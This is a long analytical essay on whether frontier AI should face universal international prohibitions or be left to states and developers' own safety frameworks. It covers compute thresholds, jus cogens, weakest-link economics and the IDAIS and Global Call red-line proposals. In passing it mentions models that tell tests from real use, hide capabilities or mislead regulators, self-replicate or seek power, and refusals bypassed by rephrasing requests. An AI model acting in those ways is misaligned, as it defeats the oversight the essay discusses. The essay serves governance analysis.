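# Worldwide prohibitions on frontier AI development and the freedom of developers to govern themselves

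## What a universal prohibition is, and what developers decide for themselves

A universal prohibition, in artificial intelligence (AI) governance, is a rule that forbids the same thing to every state and every developer, with no opt-out for national policy. No such rule yet exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Several proposals, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, would create a few such rules and leave all other questions to national law or the developers' own rules. Frontier developers now decide most questions about their models largely on their own, including what to train, how to test it, and when to start selling it.

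### From training to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Its abilities come from training rather than from hand-written instructions. During training, software adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the network's output. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

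*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a frontier model. They first collect and clean data, and can decide at this stage to leave out texts that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company's leadership decides whether to start a large run. Late in 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, postponed its next pre-training run by six weeks, to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave unfinished safety and control systems as the reason, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение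 новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026).

Further training, or post-training, makes the base model useful. Its main method is reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. The developer also chooses at this stage which requests the model should refuse. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. However, Bengio and colleagues report that tests have become less trustworthy because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

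A developer can use a model internally before any customer sees it. This used to attract little attention, but it matters more now that developers use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the outside world cannot see what happens inside these companies. According to InfoCity, Anthropic has since made its own rule that it must wait 14 days after training, a period it also chose, before using a new model to speed up further development.

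When a developer releases a closed model, it keeps the weights and gives customers access over the internet, so it can add safeguards later or withdraw access. When it releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights, and nobody can recall them. Governments have begun to intervene at the release stage. In June 2026 the US government in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 for a while. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. No statute set out when the government may refuse a release and on what evidence.

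### The developers

Few organisations can afford all this. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, tracks the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one. The other large group of developers is in China, and its best-known members include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. More than half of the known large-scale models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* come from the United States and a quarter from China, whose share has been growing.

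Counts of models somewhat overstate China's position, because its gap with the United States is larger in chips. One estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the largest American one. A worldwide rule would be easier in one respect, because two governments have jurisdiction over most of the firms that matter. But these are commercial firms, and a treaty between governments does not by itself bind them.

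### Three levels of rule

Rules for AI come from states acting together, from single states or blocs such as the European Union, and from companies. Their legal force varies, even among international rules.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state must then turn it into domestic law that its firms have to obey, a step called national implementation. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is one example. A political declaration records what governments intend but creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores it risks only its reputation. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in which they undertook to identify risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective safeguards. Companies at the same summit made a separate voluntary pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they can leave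 at any time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that sixteen companies agreed to the pledge at first and four joined later.

A universal prohibition would have to be both global and binding, but AI bans have so far been only one or the other. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the existing bans. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which has been adopted globally, calls for a prohibition of social scoring and mass surveillance but is not binding. The EU's AI Act is binding and bans practices including public social scoring and subliminal manipulation, but it applies only within the EU's jurisdiction.

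A single rule can also combine these levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but the company supplies the content. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, yet ARI finds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI is campaigning for such a law, so it has an interest in finding this gap. Still, the wording of the Californian statute supports the finding for that state, because it requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them decide where to set those thresholds.

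### Four things a prohibition can name

A ban can apply to a use of AI, a behaviour of an AI system, a capability, or an activity such as a large training run. The choice determines who has to comply and what an inspector would look for. Help with making biological weapons, which appears on most lists of intolerable risks, can fall under any of these four categories.

A ban on a use would forbid anyone to use an AI model to make a biological weapon, but the model itself would stay legal, however much it could help. This is the most familiar kind of rule, close to ordinary criminal law, and it interferes least with harmless research. But it also does the least to stop someone who is willing to break it, and punishing them afterwards is a poor remedy when the weapon could start a pandemic.

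A ban on a behaviour constrains how the developer designs the system. For example, the model must refuse to give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable help with a biological weapon, whatever the user types. Compliance depends on what the model does in tests or in service, and one successful attempt to trick it counts as a breach. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends that drafters first define what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrow the grey area between them. In this example, a textbook account of how viruses replicate would be acceptable, a working protocol for a weapon would be unacceptable, and much of practical virology would fall in between. The article would put the burden of proof on developers, but acknowledges that they probably could not meet it for many current language models. Bengio and colleagues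 support this assessment by noting that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A strict behavioural ban, taken literally, might therefore exclude models already on sale.

A ban on a capability would forbid anyone to build, or to release, a model that could give the help, even if the model always refused, because refusals can fail and thieves can steal weights. Several companies have already defined the capability for their own purposes, and METR collected their definitions in December 2025. OpenAI's "High" level meant meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level required a meaningful gain either for a trained expert working on a novel threat or for a moderately skilled person working on a known one. Google DeepMind compared the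 expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. A model could meet some of these definitions and not others, so a universal rule would have to choose one kind of user, one kind of threat and one baseline.

A universal ban would also have to specify whether it covers models that only might have the prohibited capability. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. This followed the companies' own policies, under which a capability threshold triggers protective measures. A universal ban that covered such uncertain cases would have prevented those releases.

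The last option is to forbid an activity, most often a training run above a given size. Such a rule need not mention biology. It assumes that larger runs tend to produce more capable models, and that somewhere above the size limit a model might be able to help with a weapon. An inspector could check compliance by looking at chips and electricity, without testing the model. But the rule would be poorly targeted. It would stop a very large model whose developer had removed all dangerous biology from the data, and might well miss a small specialised model for designing biological molecules.

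### Measuring a training run

The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in FLOP, above which a rule applies. The total follows from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. That is close to the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, which was for xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) Grok 4 and used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

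Two laws already use thresholds of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers who cross the threshold, but neither bans development above it.

The word "known" matters in the Grok 4 estimate because many developers do not publish the figure. Where they disclose too little, Epoch AI infers it from how well the model scores on standard tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's large model of 2026. He based the guess on the company's overall supply of chips and called it speculation.

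A fixed computation threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, a threshold set at today's frontier would, in two years, cover models trained with one twenty-fifth as much computation as the largest. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI later counted over 30 such models.

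A bigger problem for a prohibition is that models can become more capable while their training computation stays low. GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but a threshold on the final run would ignore those experiments. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models had needed no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, took this as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply pointed out that the statement covered most of the Claude models released that year, so the very largest may have used more. Even on that reading, models that advanced the frontier fell below a threshold that legislators had set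 to identify frontier models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has instead proposed limits based on pre-training loss, a measure of how well the base model predicts text, along with other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes the idea, but notes that pre-training loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

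### What internal governance consists of

Pachocki's proposal would work through internal governance, meaning a developer's own rules and bodies for deciding what to train, test, use in-house and release. The central document of internal governance is usually a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. METR found twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine named conditions for halting a release, and eight named conditions for halting development.

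Who applies the document varies by company. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. Elsewhere the task may fall to executives or the board of directors, who are also responsible for the company's revenue. The same people decide whether to release a model when test results are ambiguous, as they often are. Security is handled separately and mainly protects the model's weights, because a thief who copies them escapes every safeguard that the developer runs on its own servers. Staff reporting channels let employees tell someone with the power to act if they believe that a model is dangerous or that the company is breaking its own policy.

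Outside assessors need a developer's invitation and work on terms agreed with it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had a high degree of access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removals.

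All twelve policies in METR's comparison also allow for revision. Developers defend this as a way to keep up with what they learn about the risks, and thresholds written in 2023 would be poorly suited to the models of 2026. But it also lets a company change a limit it finds inconvenient.

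## Arguments about which rules should bind everyone and which should be left to states or firms

A company that writes its own limits can loosen them when a competitor pulls ahead. This is the basic argument for having some limits that no single company or government can change. But that argument alone could justify hundreds of worldwide rules, so people who want only a few have to explain why the list should be short and what belongs on it.

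### Why the list should be short

Governments that disagree about most things can still fear the same disasters. Neither the United States nor China would gain from an AI model that helped terrorists start a pandemic, or from one that nobody could switch off, even though the two will probably never agree on what a model may tell people about politics. A short list of prohibitions could rest on something like what the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", an agreement that people with different moral outlooks each accept for their own reasons, but between states.

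Some evidence suggests that the two countries' fears overlap. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* reports that top scientists from both agree on red lines against autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. However, a treaty would need the agreement of both governments, whose armed forces want AI for weapons and cyber operations. An agreement on general red lines could fail once officials started to write the exemptions.

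The other reason to keep the list short is that international rules have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, can involve drawn-out negotiations, and makes it harder for countries to adapt rules to their own circumstances. Some of these drawbacks recur with each rule a government accepts. Each rule also gives a government another reason to stay out, and no world government can make it join. The economist Scott Barrett discusses this problem in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Negotiators diluted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases to attract more countries, and the United States still declined to ratify it.

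Even a treaty with few prohibitions can still be long. Barrett's main example of success is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its 1990 amendments compensated developing countries for the cost of complying, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. An AI agreement might need similar provisions, on money or access to technology, before reluctant states would accept even one ban.

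Countries can also achieve similar results with different policies, which the Bennett School's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) calls functional equivalence. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data, while APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum, promotes cross-border data flows. The paper considers both policies rational responses to local economic conditions. This is a good argument for leaving data rules to states, because each country bears most of the consequences of its own choice. The argument is weaker for pandemic weapons, because a country with slightly worse controls could endanger all the others.

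### Which problems need more than one state

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts the issues more systematically, by four factors that give states a reason to act together.

Cross-border externalities are harms to people outside the country where a company built an AI system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such harms are built into AI supply chains and will probably become more frequent and more severe, because companies deploy systems globally and countries differ in their capacity for oversight.

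Regulatory arbitrage happens when firms escape strict rules by moving activity elsewhere. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, describes it as a simple game. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct it considers harmful. Companies then either adapt their products or try to evade the rule, and the government can respond to evasion by tolerating some of it or extending its rules across borders. The article calls this model naïve because it assumes that no player can influence the rules in other countries. The model still shows why a national ban might move a dangerous project abroad instead of stopping it.

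Some states lack the staff and expertise to oversee AI at all. National rules also need to fit together (interoperability). *Position* (2026), which calls for shared technical standards, points out that if one country classifies a system as low risk and another as high risk, the developer has to pay for duplicate assessments. But it also warns that common standards can entrench large firms and exclude companies from poorer countries.

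Dennis and colleagues apply the four factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international governance in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. They find weaker or mixed benefits in bias mitigation, chip distribution, data privacy, and data provenance.

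The findings help to decide where states should cooperate, but they are a poor guide to what states should prohibit. All five areas with strong benefits concern ways of overseeing, testing or reporting, and a state could join in all of them without banning anything. None of the four factors measures how severe or reversible the harm would be. For example, incompatible paperwork and an engineered pandemic both cause problems across borders, but only the pandemic could justify a rule with no opt-out.

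A prohibition also has to be clear enough that people can tell when someone has broken it. A World Economic Forum article (2025) tests candidate red lines against three criteria and finds that some fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge. The article's list also covers unauthorised surveillance, disclosure of private information and discriminatory actions. Dennis and colleagues, by contrast, found lower or mixed benefits from international action on bias and data privacy. A red line for the design of AI systems may therefore be poorly suited to a treaty.

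Together, these tests favour a universal prohibition when the harm is severe, hard to reverse and likely to cross borders, when a national ban would mostly move it to other countries, and when drafters can define the violation. Help with biological weapons easily passes all of these tests except the last. Biased hiring software causes harm too, but national law can deal with most of it.

### When one developer can harm everyone

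The strength of the case for including every country depends on how the harm arises. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes global public goods that need a single best effort, those that depend on everyone's combined efforts, and "weakest links", which depend on the states that contribute least. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again to the rest. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this group, since a pathogen released anywhere would leave every country vulnerable.

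A simple calculation applies the idea to AI. Suppose there are 20 developers, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance that all 20 get through the year safely is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Over five years it would be about 87%. Each developer could honestly describe its own risk as small while the total was intolerable.

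This conclusion depends on the assumptions, however. If 19 of the 20 developers eliminated their risk, only 2% a year would remain, so an agreement without the last developer would still greatly reduce the danger. The risks here roughly add up, as greenhouse gas emissions do, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem. It becomes one if the last developer is much more reckless than the others. A single developer with a 30% yearly chance of causing disaster would leave the world almost as exposed as the original 20 did. A partial ban could create such a developer if one state stayed out and attracted the projects that other states had banned.

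The 20 risks may not be independent either. Developers copy each other's methods, so they may make the same mistakes. If they all failed in the same years, the chance of at least one disaster would be only 2% a year, although several could happen at once.

Barrett's history of smallpox shows that an eradication programme can nearly fail even when its benefits far exceed its cost. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million extra over roughly ten years, and the benefit was about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong incentive to finish, because it could then stop vaccinating. Yet the programme was short of money throughout.

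The last company developing frontier AI may have an incentive to continue, because if all its competitors have stopped, it could have the most capable systems in the world to itself. Everyone would be better off if all developers held back, but each would prefer to be the only one that continues, a situation that economists call a prisoners' dilemma. The incentive to continue is weaker if the company or its government believes that the system could escape control and harm them too.

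Barrett concludes that a treaty is an awkward way to solve a weakest-link problem, because the solution requires every state and a treaty covers only those that choose to join. The World Health Organization partly gets around this with health regulations that bind every member state unless it explicitly rejects them.

### International law's existing short list

International law has a few rules that no state can opt out of, called peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*. The clearest guide to them is *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts. Its annex lists eight: the prohibitions on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, plus the basic rules of international humanitarian law and the right of self-determination.

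Peremptory norms are stronger than ordinary treaty rules. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. A state can avoid being bound by most customary rules if it objects persistently from the start, but it cannot avoid a peremptory norm this way. A state that breaks one cannot plead necessity or any other excuse that international law normally allows. Any other state may invoke the responsibility of the state that broke the norm, and all states must cooperate by lawful means to end a serious breach.

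To join the list, a prohibition on AI would first have to become a norm of general international law, usually through custom, although a treaty provision can also serve as the basis. Then a "very large and representative majority of States" would have to accept that nobody may depart from it and that only another peremptory norm can change it. Unanimity is unnecessary, so neither the United States nor China would have a formal veto. Evidence of acceptance can include official statements, national laws, court decisions, treaties and UN resolutions. The views of scientists, campaigners and companies, including expert calls for red lines, can provide context but do not count towards acceptance.

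The list is also short because of legal caution. When the International Law Commission discussed a draft list, it moved the list to an annex and limited it to norms it had already described as peremptory. The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* criticises the result for leaving out protection of the Earth and the basic principles of human rights law. It also quotes the Commission's view that compiling even an incomplete list would take close study of many candidates. States have also been cautious. A draft resolution in a committee of the United Nations General Assembly welcomed the end of the Commission's work but only took note of its conclusions.

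Scholars disagree about what makes a norm peremptory. Haque (2022), in *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Rights*, reads the Commission's commentaries as treating the ban on opting out as central, and argues that the norms' moral function explains them better. If that ban defines a peremptory norm, states could in principle give the status to any rule they agreed to treat as absolute. On Haque's view, a ban on using AI for mass killing would be a natural candidate, but a limit on the size of training runs would be an odd one because it is only a means to an end.

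Peremptory norms already cover some uses of AI. Opinio Juris' *Piercing the Veil* (2026) explains that international law is technology neutral, and a General Assembly resolution has affirmed that it applies to AI throughout the life cycle. A state that used AI to commit genocide would break the same rule as one that used rifles. But none of the eight peremptory norms forbids a capability or a technology, so they would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model. They are still a useful precedent for an absolute rule that almost all states accept.

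### Why developers might do better with more freedom

Developers know more about their own models than any regulator, and learn it sooner. The technology also changes faster than legislatures usually can. Nobody yet knows which safety methods work best, so it may be useful for companies to try different ones. If one worldwide rule required the wrong method, every company would make the same mistake.

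Legislators also have to base their rules on something they can measure, and training computation is an imperfect guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give OpenAI's o1-mini as another example of a capable model that a threshold would miss. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also show that the total is hard to define, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs, the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a model's learning after release. Companies could then arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. A worldwide cap on training computation would have the same problems.

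Rules based directly on dangerous capabilities have a different flaw. If a company is regulated only when it discovers that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to test for danger. This matters because the public still relies on developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

Regulating how people use AI would not necessarily be easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a bill Texas considered in 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, banking and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media. Many harmless users would have had to complete paperwork about software they did not build and could not examine.

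### Regulating how the firm manages risk

Management-based regulation, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described in 2003, is a middle course between detailed rules and complete freedom. The government requires each firm to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow the plan, rather than requiring a particular technology or result. Food-safety law, the usual example, requires producers to find the points where contamination could occur and show how they control them. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries in which firms differ too much for a single method to work and regulators struggle to measure the results.

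Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, and California's requirement that large developers write and follow a safety framework is a rule of this kind. But a firm may write a poor plan, or its managers may ignore a good one. A food regulator can find out which plans are failing by counting outbreaks. When catastrophes are rare, several years without one might mean that the plan works or only that the company has been lucky.

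Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate mainly companies rather than models. Their sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. The rules could range from basic transparency to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Between those extremes, they could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Developers might also have to report new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as new.

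Regulating firms can also address problems that have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing a secret training method, an employee sabotaging a safety system, or executives quietly abolishing an internal safeguard. But a spending threshold excludes small developers by design. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer to this. Regulating large firms can therefore support a universal prohibition but not replace it, because a prohibition would have to cover small laboratories too.

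Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would leave even more to private organisations. Governments would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose to have one certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect certified developers from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check developers. Ball expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly and thinks competition would show which approach works.

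Developers might choose the most lenient certifier under Ball's scheme. He recognises this risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that cares little about lawsuits can ignore it, which is a harder problem for anyone who wants a firm ban. Ball doubts that absolute control over all AI development is possible and aims for "a modicum of order". His scheme could govern the many decisions that a few prohibitions leave open, but it could not enforce the prohibitions.

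### Does a firm have a right to govern itself?

Arguments for leaving rules to states and to firms both appeal to local knowledge and the value of experiment, but states can also appeal to their independence. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that peoples should respect each other's independence, even when some of them are not liberal democracies. He required every society to respect basic human rights, and non-liberal ones to consult their members in some way. A people's claim to independence therefore depends partly on its members' standing in their own institutions.

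A company has no claim to self-government comparable to a state's. Employees join it for a job, investors get votes by buying shares, and most of the people its models affect have no vote. Its freedom comes from laws that let founders incorporate, limit investors' losses and protect trade secrets, and a legislature can change those laws. In international law, the peremptory right of self-determination likewise belongs to peoples and not to companies.

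In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their workers, often with wide power over their lives, and that this government is private because the workers have little say in it. She also rejects the idea that such power arises naturally from free contracts, since the law sets most of the terms. Applying her argument to the public takes an extra step because she writes about workers. But the public is in one way worse off, since a worker can resign, while a person on another continent cannot opt out of a pandemic.

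Frontier AI also doesn't fit the usual defence of private freedom, which assumes that private conduct mostly affects the people who agreed to it, because the harm can begin inside the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge during training, before there are any customers. A developer might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, or use a model with hidden flaws to build its successors. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would come too late in these cases.

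Defenders of company freedom can reasonably argue that it produces better safety work, and that governments should withdraw it where it does not. This argument does not require firms to have a right to self-rule. *The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, concedes that technology companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or a social contract, but argues that AI governance would fail without them. That is a good reason to consult companies, but it does not entitle them to a veto. Defenders can also point out that many governments have weak democratic credentials, yet nobody proposes to exclude them from treaties.

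A stronger reply is that if a democratic legislature decides to let developers set their own safety rules, the developers' freedom has public consent. But American voters, for example, can consent to a risk only for themselves, not for people in India or Brazil. The argument from consent therefore supports letting each country decide when the harm would stay within its borders, and a common rule when it would not.

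### Few rules can still be intrusive rules

Supporters often call a short list of prohibitions minimal, which can mean either that there are few rules or that the rules interfere little with what states and companies do. A short list can still interfere in extreme ways.

A ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, fits in one sentence. Yet it could end a company's main research programme, and inspectors might need to monitor every large data centre to check compliance. A ban on AI that improves itself without human control could be even more intrusive. Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips can run supervised and unsupervised research. Inspectors might have to see how a developer trains its models and how much of the research the models do themselves, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.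 In contrast, a treaty with ten separate duties to publish policies and report incidents might hardly affect daily research.

The London think tank Chatham House attributes the current deadlock partly to inspection, finding that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States has a broader objection. It hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrict them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. A shorter list of binding rules would not remove either objection, because China's concerns how deeply inspectors would look and the American one applies even to a single rule.

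Drafters can sometimes choose a broader rule that requires less inspection, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A narrower ban on dangerous training methods would leave more research legal, but inspectors would have to examine the methods. Companies might prefer the ban if they mainly want freedom to experiment, or the size limit if they mainly want to protect their secrets.

### Disagreements about facts

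Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, especially how likely a catastrophe is. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists insufficient consensus about the risks as an obstacle to cooperation. It proposes an international system of risk categories modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear and radiological events. A common scale would help officials compare incidents. But the nuclear scale rates events that have already happened, and the worst AI disasters on most lists are still hypothetical.

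In the earlier calculation, lowering each of the 20 developers' yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 0.02% would cut the combined risk from 33% to about 0.4% a year. Someone who believes the lower figure could accept the weakest-link argument and still think that a worldwide ban's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. There is no record of past disasters from which to estimate the true figure, and experts who study the same models give very different estimates.

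Reasoning also cannot establish how companies behave when governments leave them alone, how much inspectors need to see before a rival government trusts the result, or whether governments that share a fear will accept the same wording. The last becomes clear only when they start to draft.

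## What campaigns and governments have proposed to prohibit

Scientists and campaigners have written most of the proposed worldwide bans on dangerous AI. In 2026, governments signed several declarations about frontier models in which they asked for testing and information but prohibited almost nothing. Governments' binding bans mostly cover particular uses of AI, such as social scoring.

### The campaigners' texts

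Leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines for AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. A red line is a limit that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it. Under the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. It also must not seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four. This protects the tests for those four lines, which a model could pass by hiding its abilities.

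IDAIS also outlined how to enforce the lines. Each government would register models and training runs above a threshold of computation or capability. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. If a regulator accepted only proofs, no developer of a large language model could comply today, because nobody can yet prove mathematically how such a model will behave.

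The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not choose any. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the think tank The Future Society manage the campaign and launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. The campaign gives ten examples on its website, six on uses of AI and four on the behaviour of AI systems, but stresses that it endorses none of them. People with very different worries could therefore sign the same text, but readers cannot tell from a signature which bans the signatory would support.

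In 2026 the campaign reported that six areas of risk had come up independently at each of its six workshops. These were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. The campaign's own organisers and partners ran the discussions, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. One workshop, the Athens Roundtable, brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists seven areas from that meeting, including human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure, but notes that participants did not reach full consensus on the specific red lines.

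Other campaigners want a single prohibition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, made a fuller case for such a ban in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, without naming any condition for lifting it. He argues that nobody knows how to control a system vastly more capable than people, and that even a company that solved this problem could not stop a rival from building an uncontrolled one. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement, whose members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build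 it.

Miotti thinks governments could monitor the ban because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the data centres are large enough to track by satellite. He expects governments to lose this ability as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient. They may already be losing it, given Anthropic's disclosure that most of its frontier models needed no more than 10^26 FLOP.

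He also compares the task with nuclear non-proliferation and notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone built it.

None of these texts includes a complete test for a breach. An inspector would need evidence of the kinds in the last column below.

| Source | What it forbids | Who would have to comply | Evidence of a breach |
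|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | An AI system that can copy or improve itself, or create an equally capable one, without explicit human approval and assistance | Developers | Capability tests and records of who approved the work |
| | Actions by an AI system that unduly increase its power and influence | Developers | Activity logs, plus a judgement about what is undue |
| | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Developers | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
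| | The ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Developers | Simulated attacks, plus an estimate of the possible losses |
| | The ability to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | Developers | Evidence from inside the model, since ordinary tests could fail |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples only) | Giving AI authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions | Nuclear-armed states | Military procedures, which are mostly secret |
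| | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Armed forces | Records of who authorised an attack |
| | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Governments and firms | Contracts, official records and complaints |
| | AI that passes for a human without disclosure | Firms that deploy it | Conversations with the system |
| | Generating child sexual abuse material, or hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Developers and firms that deploy AI | The material itself and audits of products for children |
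| | Using AI that is more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations | Anyone who deploys it | Persuasion experiments, plus proof of a campaign |
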